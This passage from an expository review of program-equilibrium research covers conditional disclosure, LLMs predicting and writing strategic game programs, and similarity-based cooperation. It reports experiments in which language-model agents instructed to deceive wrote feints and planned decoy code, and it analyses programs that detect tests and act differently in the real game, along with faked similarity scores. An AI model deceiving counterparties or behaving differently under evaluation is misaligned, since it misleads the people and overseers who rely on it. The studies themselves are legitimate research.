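The program decides separately whether to disclose its private information and which action to take. With probability ε, it immediately decides to disclose. Otherwise, it simulates the other programs and discloses to those that would disclose in return and either play their part or join in punishing a deviator. To choose an action, it first simulates the others' disclosure decisions and punishes if any would not disclose. If all would disclose, it usually simulates their actions and plays its part if they play theirs.

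Each program occasionally skips simulating the other programs' actions and plays its part as soon as it has confirmed that they disclose their private information. In these cases it stops any simulated program that tries to start another simulation, so it sometimes punishes a program that would have cooperated. The programs use shared random numbers to stop simulating at the same depth, which ensures that they finish even with three or more players.

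Copies of this program always carry out the plan, but they are only in approximate equilibrium. If ū is the highest payoff in the game, no type can gain more than

δ = ū[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1]

by switching to another program. For ū = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the result a δ-Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The program also discloses to untrustworthy opponents with probability ε. In the war example, country 2 would reveal its weak point to a hostile country 1 about once in 100 games, at an average cost of 0.002.

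### Proving a type without giving it away

The folk theorem assumes that a player can prove its type. A country can let inspectors count its tanks, but a buyer may have no way to prove what a car is worth to them. An AI agent might prove it by showing its code, but the other side could then read the value before committing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the actions and the types they agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

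A neural network may not have parts that its owner could disclose separately. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier version of the paper, warns that disclosing a network's parameters could expose other information that an opponent can exploit, much as the inspection exposes the weak point. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, unravelling would prevent the war without any conditional disclosure.

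### Backing out of the deal

A seller who learns that the buyer values the car at $100 would like to charge close to $100. The devices prevent this because they fix the price rule before either side reveals anything. They also bind the players to carry out punishments. Celik and Peters (2014) consider this too strong an assumption. In their paper, *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, contracts bind only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, each player does whatever is then in its own interest.

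Without binding threats, country 1 would refuse the plan that gives it 0.6, because it expects 0.65 from making its usual offer. It would still accept the plan that gives it 0.675.

Disclosure can also change what a player gets by refusing. Celik and Peters consider two firms that negotiate a cartel and compete if the talks fail. Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 48, but firm 2 thinks 48 and 56 are equally likely. Firm 2's cost is equally likely to be 52, at which it competes, or 80, at which it produces nothing. By Celik and Peters's formulas, firm 1 expects a profit of 196 from competing if it doesn't know firm 2's cost. If firm 2's proposal reveals the cost, firm 1 earns about 128 when that cost is 52 and 256 when it is 80, an average of about 192. The average is lower because a low-cost firm 2 produces more when it knows that firm 1 expects strong competition. This gives firm 1 slightly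 more reason to accept the cartel.

### Staying silent

Under the folk theorem's devices, a weak country 2 gains nothing by staying silent, because country 1 has committed to offering it only 0.2 if it does. Without that commitment, a weak country 2 might benefit from silence, because country 1 might take it as a sign that country 2 was probably strong and hiding a weak point, and offer 0.6.

Players who can choose exactly what to disclose may also prefer silence. In another of the Center's examples, a village's warriors are camped on a mountain, and are stronger the higher they are. If the village and an attacker can't agree on how to divide some territory, the attacker lands paratroopers as close to the warriors as it can. The village wants the paratroopers to land high up, far from the houses. In the equilibrium the Center describes, the village discloses only if the warriors' strength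 is above about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it stays silent, which happens about 62% of the time, the attacker demands everything and they fight.

For example, when war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, a village of strength 0.3 expects about 0.58 if it stays silent and 0.5 if it discloses its strength. If the attacker commits in advance to offering 0.58 to a village of this strength, the village loses nothing by disclosing, and the attacker keeps 0.42, compared with at most 0.3 from fighting.

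The ability to disclose without such conditions can even harm the player who has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which an informed player would lose all its gains by revealing everything, as a buyer who values the good at $100 would if the seller could then set the price. It shows that in some equilibria the informed player does as well as if it could commit in advance to what it will reveal, but in others it does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

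## Programs written by language models and code read imperfectly

So far, programs have learned about each other by finding proofs or running simulations. Both are difficult when code is long and tangled, or when its owner reveals only part of it. Large language models can read such code approximately and also write the programs. Recent experiments test how well this works, and related theory examines how much information a program needs about its opponent.

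### Predicting what a program will do

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran each program to check the prediction.

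A name like "TitForTat" could reveal the answer, so they also tested the models on versions of the code without comments or revealing program names, and on versions with nearly every name scrambled. The table shows how often some of the twelve models answered correctly.

| | Original code | Program names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
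| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently followed the logic of the code, since scrambling the names made little difference. They did worse on the 85 programs that randomise. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

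The test covers only part of what a player needs to know. CooperateBot and a program that punishes every defection both cooperate with a constant cooperator, so a model could score perfectly without telling them apart.

How much a misreading costs depends on the game. Suppose each program aims for mutual cooperation, but misjudges a cooperative opponent 12% of the time, roughly o4-mini's error rate, and then defects, hunts hare or dares. With the payoffs from earlier sections, the players would average:

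| | No mistakes | Independent mistakes | Both always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 3.46 | 3.88 |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 2.83 | 1.56 |

Two players who rely on the same language model may often make the same mistakes. This helps them in the Stag Hunt, where hunting hare harms neither player if both do it, but in Chicken they crash if both mistakenly drive straight.

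### Programs that language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read the other's code as it played. Each agent then saw the results and the other's program and wrote a new version, for ten versions in all. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one red coin and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking either coin, but when a player takes the coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is tempted to take a gain that causes the other a larger loss.

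The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deceit, and some to mislead the opponent when this helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. Deceptive agents tried to exploit the opponent most often, and only they frequently used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead.

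In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to hide this with a decoy function that looked like a simpler strategy. The finished program did look one move ahead, but it did not include the decoy, and anyone who read the code closely could have seen how it worked.

Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types earned most against cooperative agents, which the other two types moderately exploited. The researchers then simulated populations in which types with above-average payoffs spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

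These results are weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation. Programs relied on the opponent's code much less after their first version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which needs only the history of play.

A smaller experiment relied more directly on code. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was meant to cooperate with similar programs, without seeing the other's work. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they both cooperated again 305 of 306 times. Exact text-matching would have failed, so this is some evidence of robustness. But the instructions suggested crude tests, such as counting the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the other program, and Oesterheld's story of the early tournament shows how easily an opponent can fool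 such tests.

### Writing a reply to the other program

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model, o4-mini, as an approximate interpreter of the opponent's code. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Start with one program for each player.
2. Keep player 2's program fixed and show its code to the model, which writes a reply for player 1.
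3. Run the reply in a sandbox. If it fails, return the error message to the model.
4. Play the two programs against each other and give the model a full record of moves and payoffs.
5. Use this feedback to revise the model's instructions, and have it write a better reply. Repeat a fixed number of times.
6. Swap the players' roles and continue. At the end, keep the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

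They tested the loop on three coordination games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the simplest, the players get 2, 1 or 3 if they both choose the first, second or third action, and nothing if their choices differ. The Climbing Game is riskier:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
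| **Player 1 chooses C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In the Penalty Game, the players get 10 if one chooses the first action and the other the third, 2 if both choose the second, and a negative payoff if both choose the first or both choose the third. Otherwise they get nothing.

The programs reached the best outcome immediately in the first two games, where each player got 3 and 11 respectively, and within one update in the Penalty Game, where each got 10. They did less well on a fourth task, in which two agents collected food on a grid and both had to load each item at the same moment. Some runs came close to the best result seen, but the average fluctuated and fell in later steps.

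Success in the Climbing Game takes more than best replies. If player 2's program chooses B, player 1's best reply is also B, and the loop could stay there, with each player getting 7. The programs must have started well, or the model must have tried something better than a best reply.

This loop also differs from a program game in that the language model reads the opponent's code while writing, but the finished program does not, so it can't make its cooperation depend on the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to such a program is always to defect. In Chicken, if the first program dares, the best reply is to swerve, and the first player has no reason to change. Choosing the pair of programs with the highest total payoff wouldn't lead to equal treatment either, because every outcome without a crash has the same total.

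### Beliefs instead of source code

A program may also have to act on partial information. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program in a fixed library. At one extreme, it assigns probability 1 to the true opponent, as in an ordinary program game. At the other, it is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

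Programs designed to read code need a rule for acting on such a belief. TauDupocBot, for example, adapts DupocBot, the length-limited FairBot. For each program in the library, TauDupocBot searches for a proof that the program would cooperate with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen caution threshold. Unlike DupocBot, it can cooperate with a defector, because the belief may assign most of the probability to the wrong programs.

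### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can replace any program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. This could happen if the opponent learns only how a program behaves on a fixed list of tests, and the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomising have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's Nash equilibria without randomising. To see why, suppose two programs play a₁ and a₂, and player 1 would do better by playing some other action x against a₂. Player 1 can then submit a program that plays x but looks the same as the original. Player 2's program receives the same belief and still plays a₂, so player 1 gains and the original pair was not an equilibrium.

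This eliminates good outcomes only where the players need a threat to sustain them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. In Chicken, the outcome in which both players swerve is lost, but the two in which one dares and the other swerves remain. The Stag Hunt keeps its best outcome because neither hunter wants to deviate from it, and the two firms can still settle on standard A or B for the same reason.

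A good outcome can be prevented even if only one player can secretly replace its program, because that player's action must still be a best response to the other's. If Bobble could secretly replace its AI with one that defects, Alice would walk out, even if the AI could read her program perfectly.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues then varied the information about the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using their earlier library of eight programs. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. They built beliefs about the opponent in two ways, giving more probability either to programs that behave like the true opponent or to programs with similar source code.

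For example, suppose a program's probability halves for each of the eight library members against which it acts differently from the true opponent. When TauDupocBot faces its own copy, the belief assigns 50% to the copy, 12.5% to TitForTatBot and about 1.6% to CooperateBot. Only these three programs pass the test, and their probabilities total about 64%, so TauDupocBot cooperates at a caution level of 0.6 but defects at 0.7.

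The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on source code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution level of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium results in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population evolves to it. Below the thresholds, populations evolve to mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycle and cooperate about 20% of the time.

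These thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Both methods give the true opponent the highest probability whenever transparency is above 0, so a program that picked the most likely candidate would always identify its opponent. The tested programs instead use the probabilities as given. Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the unsolved question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation at high caution levels can appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return at high transparency.

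### Seeing only how similar the programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study programs that receive even less information than a belief. Their only input is a number measuring how different the two programs are. Unlike Duclaux and colleagues' beliefs, this number depends on both programs, so a player who changes their program also changes its input.

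In their main example, each program cooperates if the measured difference is at most its own threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold in its program to 1 − x, for x up to ½. This increases the measured difference, so player 2's program defects with probability x. Player 1's program also has a stricter threshold, so it defects with probability 2x. With the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, player 1 gains 2x by cooperating less and loses 3x because player 2 also cooperates less, so lowering the threshold reduces player 1's payoff by x.

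The players still have to choose the same threshold. Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium, but some of these equilibria involve little cooperation. If player 1 chooses ½ and player 2 chooses ¾, player 1 cooperates with probability ¼ and player 2 with probability ½. Their average payoffs are then 1.25 and 0.25, instead of 2 each.

The same calculation for Chicken gives a slightly different result. If both programs swerve up to a threshold of 1 and player 1 lowers it by x, player 1 averages

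3 + 2x − 24x².

This is more than 3 for small x, so always swerving is not an equilibrium. A shared threshold of 17/18 is an equilibrium, at least among programs of this kind. Each program then dares in 1 of every 18 games on average, they crash in 1 of every 324, and each player averages 2.96.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any pair of independently randomised strategies that gives each player more than the minimax payoff. But the proof uses a measure made for the purpose, which works much like text-matching because it gives no difference for the agreed pair of programs and a difference for any deviation.

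A second theorem, on equilibrium selection, applies to symmetric games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects of the players' actions, as in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. If the similarity measure meets some natural conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players must give them the same payoff. One condition is that no program seems more similar to a given program than its own copy does. The theorem covers the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma but not the Stag Hunt or Chicken, where the effect of one player's action depends on what the other does.

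The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that started from random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other ended up defecting in essentially all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

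### Similarity scores in Chicken

Most of this evidence concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma or close relatives such as the Coin Game. In Lin and colleagues' coordination games, the players want exactly the same thing. None of these four studies includes an experiment on Chicken or bargaining, where the players disagree about which efficient outcome to choose.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) include Chicken and the Stag Hunt as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, but their language models choose actions directly instead of writing programs. They told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, but always defected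 at 100%.

In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the score affected behaviour mostly when it was low. Cooperation based on similarity was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

To explain such choices, Kundu and colleagues propose a model in which a player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b. With the Chicken payoffs used here, their model predicts that each player dares with probability

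(1 − b)/(6(1 + b)).

This is 16.7% when b is 0, as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium, 5.6% when b is ½, and 0 when b is 1. Two-thirds of the fall happens as b rises from 0 to ½, which is roughly consistent with the experiment. The model explains the Stag Hunt less well. With the payoffs used here, a low score makes no difference to either of its safe outcomes, and both agents hunting hare stops being an equilibrium only when b is above ¾.

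A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. In Chicken, a player who could fake a high score might persuade an opponent that trusts it to swerve, and could then dare and get a payoff of 5.
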